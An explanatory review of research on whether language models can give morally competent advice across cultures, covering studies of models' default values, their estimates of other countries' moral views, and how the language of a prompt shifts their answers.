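# Can morally competent language models behave well across cultures without new bias or exclusion?

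## What does it mean for a language model to be morally competent across cultures?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in very large collections of writing. A few companies supply most of the widely used models, and the people who use them live under different laws, religions and ideas of decent conduct. Research on moral competence across cultures studies how one model should respond to people who disagree about right and wrong, and whether it can serve them all without favouring one group's norms or caricaturing another's. Culture here means a group's shared norms, values and practices. Most studies use country or language as a proxy for culture because these are the easiest to record.

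In an example from *MIT Technology Review*, a user asks a chatbot whether to order the pork chops. For many diners the answer depends on taste and price, but for an observant Muslim or Jew, or a vegetarian, it is no. Nothing in the question shows which kind of diner is asking, so the model has to answer as if the diner had no relevant commitments, guess from clues such as a name, mention that dietary rules may matter, or ask. This case is relatively easy because hardly anyone thinks an observant diner should break their own rule. Divorce, abortion and blasphemy are harder because people also disagree about what others may do.

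### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, drew the field's central distinction in a February 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the cause, and moral competence as producing such outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from their use of it. Good performance is decent evidence of competence in people, but much weaker evidence in language models, because their training text already contains so many moral questions along with the answers.

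The pork chop example shows why this matters for people who are not typical of their group. Suppose a model's training has tied Muslim names closely to avoiding pork. The model will advise most Muslim users correctly and do well on a test made of typical cases. But it will also warn a user with a Muslim name who eats pork, and fail to warn a Seventh-day Adventist called John Smith who doesn't. A competent model would base its answer on the diner's own commitments, and would change its answer if those commitments changed.

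Haas and colleagues set out three challenges for anyone trying to establish competence:

- The *facsimile problem* is that a model may reproduce patterns of moral reasoning from its training data, and an evaluator who sees only the output has trouble telling this from reasoning about the case.
- *Moral multidimensionality* is that a good answer usually depends on many considerations at once, so a competent model has to respond to the relevant ones and ignore the rest. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the university where the co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, gives the example of lying to a spouse: a surprise party can excuse the lie, and the day of the week cannot.
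- *Moral pluralism* is that what counts as appropriate varies between cultures and between areas of life, while one model serves them all.

In Freire and colleagues' description of pluralism, a single model can generate answers from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint. A model that can express many outlooks is useful to a diverse public only if something reliably determines which one it expresses. Better tests can help with the facsimile problem and multidimensionality, but according to UAB Reporter, no clever test will solve pluralism.

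Competence in this sense does not require consciousness or legal responsibility. Freire and colleagues distinguish it from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for one's conduct, and from moral status, which concerns whether others can wrong the system. They add that even the word "competence" is contested when applied to systems that do not care about anyone.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had 590 people compare moral analyses by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the best analyses written by lay people. On twelve scenarios from published research, no model did worse than the lay writers on any of five aspects of moral reasoning. The researchers then wrote twelve new scenarios that hid the morally important facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying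 the important facts. The assessments of what mattered also have a cultural slant, since 69% of the assessors in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada.

Seth Lazar, a co-author of that study, has since argued that such pessimistic results underestimate the models. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) took dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written marking schemes and asked models to write their own. The schemes from GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' considerations, while the same models' free-form answers had scored only about 70% against the philosophers' schemes. Four small models covered almost as much, including one with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that covered 81%. So even weak models can list the considerations relevant to a case, though Zhu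 and Lazar accept that organising them into a sound answer is a different task.

Language models' moral decisions can depend on how a situation is worded. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models simulated jobs that each ended in a dilemma. The dilemmas involved a chemical leak, a possible sale to a confused pensioner, and a customer's question about data policy. They wrote each scenario in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact. For eight of the nine models, rewording changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one case. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring did not favour either option. On the data question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the policy, Kimi K2.6 mostly followed the company's instruction to hold back, and both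 scored well. Three scenarios are a small sample, but a developer can hardly fit a model's verdicts to local norms if rewording the question can reverse them.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for a stable ranking of values behind the choices of five models, including GPT-5.2. They presented pairs of wrongs, such as physical harm and disloyalty, and asked which was worse. In 26 of 30 sets, swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or the places where no ranking fitted. Sanctity, the category that includes food taboos, was the least settled, ranking as the gravest wrong in some cases and the slightest in others. The team also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of several consistent rankings, and only 13 of 60 sets passed. Such a mixture is roughly what one would expect from a model that held several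 moral outlooks in parallel, as Haas and colleagues recommend for models with many users. The researchers ran every model without step-by-step reasoning, which can change a model's conclusions.

All of these models are older than the ones on sale in December 2026, so the findings need to be retested. For now, they suggest that models can readily draw on moral considerations but apply them unevenly. May told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

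### Where a model's values come from

In *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage of the *Nature* paper, Vera Demberg, a computational linguist at Saarland University, separated two questions that she called open: how a model that serves many cultures should work, and how to achieve that technically. Answering one would not answer the other. Philosophers could agree that a model should adapt to its users while engineers still had no reliable way to make it do so. Engineers could also perfect a method for switching a model between moral codes, even though nobody should use it. The technical question depends on how a model acquires its value leanings.

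Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict text across an enormous corpus. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes this stage as the source of the model's grammar and general knowledge. The model also learns moral language at this stage. If the corpus contains more American newspapers than Indonesian sermons, the model sees more examples of how American newspapers praise and blame. The developer then fine-tunes the model on example questions paired with good answers.

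Preference training follows. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the usual method, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) outlines, a second network called a reward model learns from these choices to give any text a score, and the developer adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. The mathematics shows why earlier leanings can survive. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the result as

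π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y)) / Z_x

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before this stage, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z_x makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward scales the base probability, so an answer that was very unlikely at first needs a very large reward to become likely.

Christian and colleagues found that the reward models have inherited leanings too. They compared ten, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. One developer had used the same preference data to train a version on each. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. The team traced the difference to the pretrained models, which were trained before any raters were involved.

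Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through the later stages of training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change in the models' stances came from fine-tuning on example answers, and it happened early. With examples from real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 in one Llama model, mostly within the first tenth of training. With a different set of examples, the same model moved towards supporting immigration. The researchers suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which had written the answers in the chatbot conversations, so one company's caution may have passed into another company's model. Preference training on standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values.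 It did shift the model when the researchers built pairs of answers that differed clearly in values.

The first study measured one-word rankings, while the second measured stances in full answers, and Bhatia and colleagues did not examine pretraining. Both studies are still evidence against the idea that a model's values are simply those of its raters.

Written instructions are the last stage in shaping a model's behaviour. A business that builds on a model can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and users add their own requests. Neither changes the trained model, so a system prompt that asks for local norms works on top of leanings from every earlier stage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a constitution that describes the values it wants them to have and discusses how they should weigh the wishes of the company, the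 businesses that build on them and the people who use them. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

### Two questionnaires

Researchers who compare a model's expressed values with those of a population mostly use surveys written for people, such as the World Values Survey. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, asking largely the same questions in dozens of countries. For example, respondents rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

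The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from psychology, is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, but weigh them differently. In one item, respondents rate how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to their judgement of right and wrong, on a scale from not at all to extremely relevant. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have widely adopted the theory for models as well as people.

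Researchers measure cultural alignment by giving a model such items and comparing its answers with a country's. It is narrower than moral competence. A model could match the Egyptian average on divorce exactly and still give dangerous advice to an Egyptian woman who asks how to leave a violent husband. The average also obscures disagreement among Egyptians.

### Four ways to fail

A model can impose one culture's norms on everyone, usually by treating that culture's answers as neutral. Advice to put your own wishes before your parents' may seem like common sense in one country and a sign of bad character in another. Part of the cause is the data. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) points out that datasets for ethical reasoning rely on Western-leaning annotators, and warns that averaging their judgements may hide real differences in values.

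The obvious remedy, adapting to the user, can lead to two further errors. First, the model can misrepresent a culture. If it treats avoiding pork as a purely Jewish and Muslim practice, it will mislead someone cooking for Ethiopian Orthodox guests, whose church also forbids pork. Second, the model can stereotype an individual, even when its description of the group is accurate. Most observant Muslims avoid pork, but a user called Fatima may be neither observant nor Muslim. Better data about cultures helps with misrepresentation, but it does little to prevent stereotyping and may make the model more confident in a wrong guess about a user.

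The remaining failure is to serve some communities worse than others, or not at all. A model may write clumsily in their language, lack knowledge of their institutions, or miss dangers that are obvious locally. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark project for AI risk across languages and cultures, argues that regional experts should probe models for local harms that Western testing overlooks. It also cites evidence that automated judges, the models that developers use to grade other models, agree poorly with human raters, especially in languages with little digital text. Developers who rely on these judges will therefore get the least reliable results for the communities their models serve worst.

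## Whose moral views do today's models express and understand?

Asking a model whether divorce is justifiable shows its default, the view it expresses without information about the user. Asking it how Moroccans would answer the same question shows how well it can estimate what other people believe. A model with thoroughly American defaults could still advise a Moroccan user well if it understood Moroccan views. A model that gets those views wrong will misrepresent Moroccans when it tries to adapt to them.

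Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, took both measurements on the same four models. They asked each model 101 questions from the World Values Survey in English, without mentioning a country. Then they asked it, in the local language, to predict how someone from each of 13 countries would answer. They scored the distance from the real survey answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

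| Model | Distance of default answers | Distance of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.283 |

All four models' predictions were closer to the survey than their default answers were, so the models have some knowledge of other countries that does not show in their defaults. The difference was small for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini gave a usable prediction only 79% of the time. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because the models gave one answer per question, while the survey records how a whole population divided. If 62% of a country answers yes to a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.38 away from the survey result.

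### Default values

Early studies found that language models expressed Western values by default. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. The model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of the cultural values of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values (EurekAlert!, *ChatGPT cultural values map*). All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant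 European countries.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, most of them newer, with a survey based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The survey scores a country on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, each with a midpoint of 50. They had each model complete the survey 50 times without naming a culture, then added up the differences between its scores and those of each of six countries. Five models were nearest to the United States: DeepSeek-V3.1 (52 points away), GPT-5 (87), DeepSeek-V3 (97), GPT-4.1 (108) and Claude Opus 4 (114). GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were nearest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six.

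DeepSeek is a Chinese company, yet its two models were on average more than 40 points per dimension away from China. A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to a model's defaults. The Iranian result deserves less weight. Llama 3.1 was 68 points from Iran, but it was also only 79 from India and 82 from France, and these three countries have little in common. A model that answers near the middle of most scales will be close to any country with middling scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) also found that the framing of a question could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the twenty models held.

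With only six countries to choose from, one is always the nearest, however far away it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a much wider comparison, between 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They scored people and models on the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which include tradition, power and self-direction. Each model received 150,000 queries, enough to measure how much its answers varied as well as their average. The distance between a model *m* and a country *c* then has two parts:

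W² = ‖μ_m − μ_c‖² + S(Σ_m, Σ_c)

Here μ is the average position on the ten values, Σ describes how the answers vary around it, and S is zero when the model and the country vary in the same way. The largest distance W between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even their closest country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in averages. Answers from 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those from any country.

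On this evidence, "American" only roughly fits the models' defaults. Zhang and colleagues describe a narrow, idealised profile that no national population shares. It most resembles a type of respondent who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and about a tenth of the people surveyed fit that type. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, responded to 625 scenarios that the researchers designed, while the people took a survey. This difference may explain some of the gap.

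*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) also reports idealised answers and covers newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which the researchers ran in October 2026. Each model rated 12 survey items from 1 to 6 in the role of many invented respondents. Three of these models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and Opus used only a little. The main finding, given in the title, concerns the motives of simulated people, so it bears more on idealisation than on whose culture the models favour.

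### When people disagree

National averages hide the disagreement within each country, and people who ask for moral advice are often caught up in that disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on individual dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum may have been in the models' training data, so the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms and threw out every retelling that it could still trace to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas, 7.2% of the total, with 51,776 human judgements.

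The researchers gave each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the people's share. If 60% of commenters find an action acceptable and the model does so in 95% of its runs, the gap is 35 percentage points. They tested ten models, including o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The GPT models had an average gap of about 25 points. A panel that pooled the answers of different models had a slightly smaller gap of 22 points.

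Models and people agreed closely when at least nine in ten commenters gave the same verdict, but agreement fell as commenters became more divided. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because even the best models tended to settle on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Russo and colleagues point out that people probably need advice most in these unclear cases.

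This gap is not necessarily a fault, because a thoughtful adviser who hears the same story thirty times should perhaps give the same verdict each time, even if thirty strangers would disagree with one another. The reasons behind the verdicts are more revealing. Russo and colleagues used another model to extract the values mentioned in each explanation, and sorted them into 60 groups. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's.

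Some of this difference is unsurprising, because thousands of commenters will mention more values than ten models. The commenters also don't represent humanity, since they all use one English-language forum and like to judge strangers. This limits what the study can show about cultures, but it also makes the result more striking, because the models drew on a narrower range of values than a single online community.

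The researchers widened the range of values by working out which ones people tend to mention for each topic, drawing a small random set of them for each run, and telling the model to judge the dilemma by that set. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. The models can therefore reason from less common values when someone supplies them. The value sets came from the same commenters whose verdicts were the target, so the method still needs to be tested on a community without such a record of comments.

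### Estimating other people's morals

Aliah Zewail and colleagues tested how accurately models represent the moral views of people in different countries in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The survey used a six-part version of Moral Foundations Theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that rewards should follow merit) and calls sanctity "purity".

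As Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, recounts, the team asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements from one to five. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. They also ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. To measure the overall error for a country *c*, they used the Euclidean distance across the six foundations *f*:

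d_c = √ Σ_f (m_cf − h_cf)²

Here m is the model's estimate and h is the human average. A model that was off by half a point on all six foundations would have a distance of about 1.2. Squaring removes the direction of each error, so the distance measures how far off a model is about a country, but not whether its estimates are too high or too low. The researchers checked the direction by looking at each foundation separately.

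The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They set care and authority too high for Western nations, and equality and purity too low for most countries, especially less Westernised ones. So the models understated how much non-Western people care about morality, rather than simply exaggerating how traditional they are. This included their concern for equality, which Western readers may think of as their own value.

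A model that underestimates how much purity matters to people, including food taboos, may treat a user's rule against pork as a mild preference and suggest a dish the user would never eat. Dolan gives the example of a mental health chatbot that puts individual boundaries above family loyalty when advising someone from an East Asian culture. Russo and colleagues found that models rely heavily on autonomy, which would push their advice in the same direction.

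The team tested whether the pattern came from using English questions or from relying on Moral Foundations Theory. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. The team then repeated the comparison with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that traces morality to seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and showing bravery, and found the same pattern in data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

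The main survey ran online, so its respondents may be better educated and more globally connected than their compatriots. People in different countries also use rating scales differently. If people in one country choose "five" where equally concerned people in another choose "four", a model that doesn't adjust for this will seem to underestimate moral concern in the first country. A second questionnaire does not rule this out. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and the study does not show whether newer models make the same errors.

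Later studies have examined other kinds of norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who judged how appropriate each of 15 everyday behaviours was in each of ten situations. The models made societies look more alike than they are and got some of the differences wrong. The respondents were mostly students, with an average age of 28, so they do not represent whole nations. But their answers on belief in God and two other values correlated well with those from representative national surveys (0.73 to 0.85).

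*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports a more favourable result for differences between countries, finding that models' estimates of moral views were accurate across countries but unreliable across years. Models had to estimate, for example, what share of adults in Argentina in 2017 would choose each point on a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality is justifiable. An out-of-date estimate can mislead a user as much as one that reflects another country's views. A young woman in a country where views on divorce have changed quickly may get advice suited to her grandmother's generation.

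These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish ranking countries correctly from estimating their scores correctly. Suppose three countries truly score −1, 0 and 1 on some norm, and a model estimates −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Its ranking is perfect, but it has shrunk the differences by more than half. If it instead places every country half a point too low, the ranking is still perfect but every estimate is wrong. A model can therefore correctly rank Morocco as more religious than Sweden and still underestimate how much purity matters to Moroccans.

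In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, the benefit of asking a model for a prediction instead of its own view also depended on the subject. It was largest for questions about religion, where national differences are large and well known, and small for trust in institutions, which GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated in India and underestimated in China. The gains were also small for Britain, Canada and the United States, where there was less to correct and the models struggled with finer distinctions. Success on well-known differences between countries is therefore weak evidence that a model understands lesser-known ones.

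### Possible causes

If these gaps come from the training text, developers need more writing from the places whose moral views models get wrong. But if they come from the raters, or from the safety training that makes a chatbot polite and harmless, extra text alone will not remove them.

Some evidence suggests that training text shapes the values a model expresses. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran in 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had added much safety training. Over 93% of the model's training text was in English. The researchers had it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, then compared the values in the summaries with those in the originals. GPT-3's summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal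 by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the original values, perhaps because people from different cultures had already negotiated the wording.

These distortions appeared before extensive safety training, so they can arise without it. The study is small and qualitative, and it examines summaries rather than survey answers. Still, it is consistent with Christian and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models inherit value leanings from pretraining. Zewail and colleagues also found that models tended to be more accurate about countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. A free press may give models more text to learn from, but those countries are also rich and Western, which could explain the accuracy just as well.

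Even if the training text is at fault, the problem could be either that too little of it covers a country or that plenty does but describes the country badly, for instance because foreigners wrote it. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, notes that earlier work has not clearly separated these explanations. In that study, accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure that the researchers supplied in the prompt. If that holds for moral questions too, giving a model good local data may work better than relying on what it learned in training.

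The argument that raters are to blame for the errors rests mostly on plausibility. Mohammad Atari, a co-author of the *PNAS* study, told Dolan that the errors probably reflect both the training data and how developers turn models into chatbots. That process often relies on Western raters. But his team tested finished models, so the study can't show how much each stage contributed. Training experiments by Bhatia and colleagues come closer to a test. Standard preference data barely changed the models' stances, which is evidence against raters being the main cause. However, the experiments measured the models' own stances, not the accuracy of their estimates about countries.

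Zhang and colleagues blame alignment training, the stages after pretraining, for the narrow profile they found. They argue that developers deliberately constrain models to be stable and controllable. Commercial models did cluster more tightly than open ones, which fits this explanation, but the two groups also differ in size and training text. A direct test would ask a single model the same questions about 48 countries after pretraining, after fine-tuning and after preference training, to see when the errors appear. Researchers outside the large companies could run this test on open models whose developers release a copy from each stage.

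## Does a model take on a culture's values when it is addressed in that culture's language?

A model trained on millions of pages of Arabic might answer an Arabic question much as Arabic speakers would. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, call this the intuitive hypothesis. It assumes that people express their moral outlook in what they write, and that a model learns that outlook from their texts. If the hypothesis holds, developers would have less need to ask users about themselves, because the language of the question would lead the model to apply the right norms.

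For this to work, the answers must change with the language, and the change must bring them closer to the speakers' views. Suppose h is the average view in a country, m_E is the model's answer in English and m_L is its answer in the local language. Using the local language helps only if

|m_L − h| < |m_E − h|

Suppose the people of a country rate the justifiability of divorce at 3 out of 10, and a model rates it at 6 in English. A rating of 4 in the local language would be closer to the people's rating, but a rating of 10 would be further from it than the English one. Many studies show only that a model's ratings differ between the two languages, not whether the local-language rating is closer to the people's.

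### Do the answers change?

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) translated two English collections of moral questions into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. MoralExceptQA contains 148 cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule. ETHICS has over 130,000 scenarios in five parts, covering common sense, duty, justice, welfare and virtue. The researchers gave the questions to seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and had each model reason in the language of the question. They scored the verdicts against the original answer key on a scale from 0 to 1.

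How much the scores changed between English and Urdu depended on the subject. On the virtue questions, the seven models scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in English but between 0.22 and 0.65 in Urdu. On the welfare questions, four of the seven did at least as well in Urdu as in English.

The models' explanations also changed with the language. Another model, Llama 3.3, labelled the ethical theories behind them, and its labels showed more appeals to duty and divine command in Hindi and Urdu, and more to consequences and social agreements in English and Spanish. Farid and colleagues note that this pattern resembles World Values Survey results, which seems to support the hypothesis. But sanctity influenced verdicts more strongly in English than in Hindi or Urdu, the opposite of what one would expect from the populations. They conclude that the models' moral leanings reveal more about data and modelling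 than about what communities value.

Farid and colleagues sort the problems into five types. A model may reason from an ethical theory that is not dominant in the culture, or reach opposite verdicts on the same case in two languages. Its explanations may focus on different stages of reasoning, its moral reasoning may be weaker in languages with little training text, and it may stress some values, especially care, wherever it is used. Opposite verdicts are the easiest to recognise as a fault, since a bilingual user could get conflicting advice about medical consent. A mismatch of theories is harder to establish. Farid and colleagues give the example of Urdu answers favouring duty while English answers favour consequences, but elsewhere they say the same contrast matches survey data.

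Changing the language of a prompt can make a model more likely to use moral terms. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude models had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the prompt did not mention ethics or civilians. In the desperate version of the scenario, Claude Opus used the Japanese word *dōgi* (moral duty) in 37% of its Japanese runs and the English word "moral" in 3% of its English runs. The memory of Hiroshima may not explain this difference, because Claude Sonnet used moral vocabulary more often in French (93%) than in Japanese (80%) when its side was dominant, and France has nuclear weapons. The researchers also chose the keywords after reading the answers, so the result is exploratory.

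### Do they move towards the speakers?

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, 100 times in each of eight languages. GPT-3.5's average score for care was 4.70 out of 5 across English, French, Spanish and Russian, but 4.07 across Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. In a comparison with human respondents in six of the languages, the models' answers were relatively close to people's in English and further away in Arabic and Japanese. This gives little support to Aksoy's view that such differences are a sign that models adapt to a language instead of imposing English norms on it.

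In a wider comparison, Vicario and colleagues asked a single model, GPT-4o-mini, 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart about whether acts such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence are justifiable. They asked each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used in a country, then weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. The answers differed a good deal between languages but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

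The model's answers were close to Western views on some subjects but not all. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers in all languages fell near the range found in Western countries, which removed much of the real disagreement between those countries and the rest of the world. Its answers condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost everywhere, and more strongly than people do. Populations mostly agree in rejecting political violence, but the model's answers on it varied widely and so exaggerated the differences.

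Neither study reports whether people's views are closer to the model's answers in their own language or to its answers in English, which is the comparison that matters most. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does make this comparison. It builds on a study of 598 people about how strongly European Americans and Latin Americans express various emotions. Latin Americans favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, while European Americans favoured those that set a person apart, such as pride. The researchers told six models to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They questioned the Mexican and Chilean personas in Spanish, as in the human study, and then again in English. A model gained a point for each human pattern it reproduced and lost one for each it reversed.

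| Model | Score with Spanish prompts | Score with English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 5 |

All six models did better in English, so Spanish did not bring their answers closer to Latin American norms, even though it is one of the best-represented languages online. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that English text may contain more information about Latin American culture than Spanish text does, and that many Latin Americans are bilingual. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to choose lower numbers in Spanish. Nearly all the improvement came from two patterns that compare Latin Americans with European Americans, and in the original runs the models gave the Latin American ratings in Spanish and the European American ones in English. Lower numbers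 in Spanish would therefore make Latin Americans seem less expressive, regardless of what the models had learned about them.

Stories can be used to test a model's values without rating scales. One reader of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that people with plenty should share. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, into all 14 languages. People from those countries wrote 588 morals for the summaries. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote morals too, while playing a native speaker from each country.

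Almost all the models wrote morals that varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". When Wu and Piper also wrote the instructions in the local language, GPT-4o's morals became even more alike and Gemini's became somewhat more varied, but both models' morals became less similar to people's. The researchers attributed this drop in similarity to longer answers that stuck closely to the plot, so it may reflect style as much as values.

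Much of the variety that the models lacked was between individuals rather than cultures. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the morals that people wrote for stories in different languages had a similarity of about 0.42, and those written in the same language scored only 0.011 higher. The study had only three people per story in each language, so it could easily have missed subtler cultural differences. Readers slightly preferred human-written morals from their own culture to those from other cultures, but they liked GPT-4o's morals best. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore not notice the missing variety.

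These two experiments told the models which nationality to adopt, so they do not quite test whether a model adapts unprompted. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of language from that of naming a country by using prompts in the user's language with and without the country named. Compared with English prompts that named no country, all the other conditions moved the answers towards collectivist values, which is some support for the hypothesis. But when the country was named, switching to the local language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. A third model's answers changed with the stated country but not with the language. If the language itself carried a culture's values, one would expect the models' answers to move in the same direction.

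The most favourable evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which compares moral ratings in nine languages. When a situation was ambiguous, answers in Danish and Japanese were harsher on officials who exploit the public than answers in Hindi and Bengali. This roughly matches perceived corruption in the countries' institutions. Thai broke the pattern, with fairly lenient ratings in ambiguous situations and much stricter ones in explicit ones. Even where the pattern holds, it may not be what users want. People who live with corruption do not necessarily approve of it, and a model that treats bribes as more acceptable in Hindi could fail an Indian user who wants to report one.

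Overall, the language of a prompt clearly changes a model's answers but does not reliably bring them closer to the views of that language's speakers. In Zewail and colleagues' tests in local languages, the models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. Most of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are likely to be better at languages such as Urdu. That should reduce errors from misunderstood questions, but it would not by itself give a model the speakers' values.

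### Other reasons for a shift

The simplest explanation for a model answering differently in another language is that it is less able in that language. The virtue questions in ETHICS ask whether a person in a short scenario shows a particular trait, so answering them depends heavily on knowing exactly what the word for that trait means. Mistral scored 0.88 on them in English, 0.23 in Hindi and 0.22 in Urdu. A drop this large looks more like a failure to do the task than a South Asian view of virtue. On MoralExceptQA, another model, OLMo 2, answered 74% of the English questions in the required format but only 14% of the Chinese ones, and the accuracy scores leave out the questions it didn't answer in that format. The answer key also came with the English originals, so a model that did adopt Urdu speakers' values could lose marks for it.

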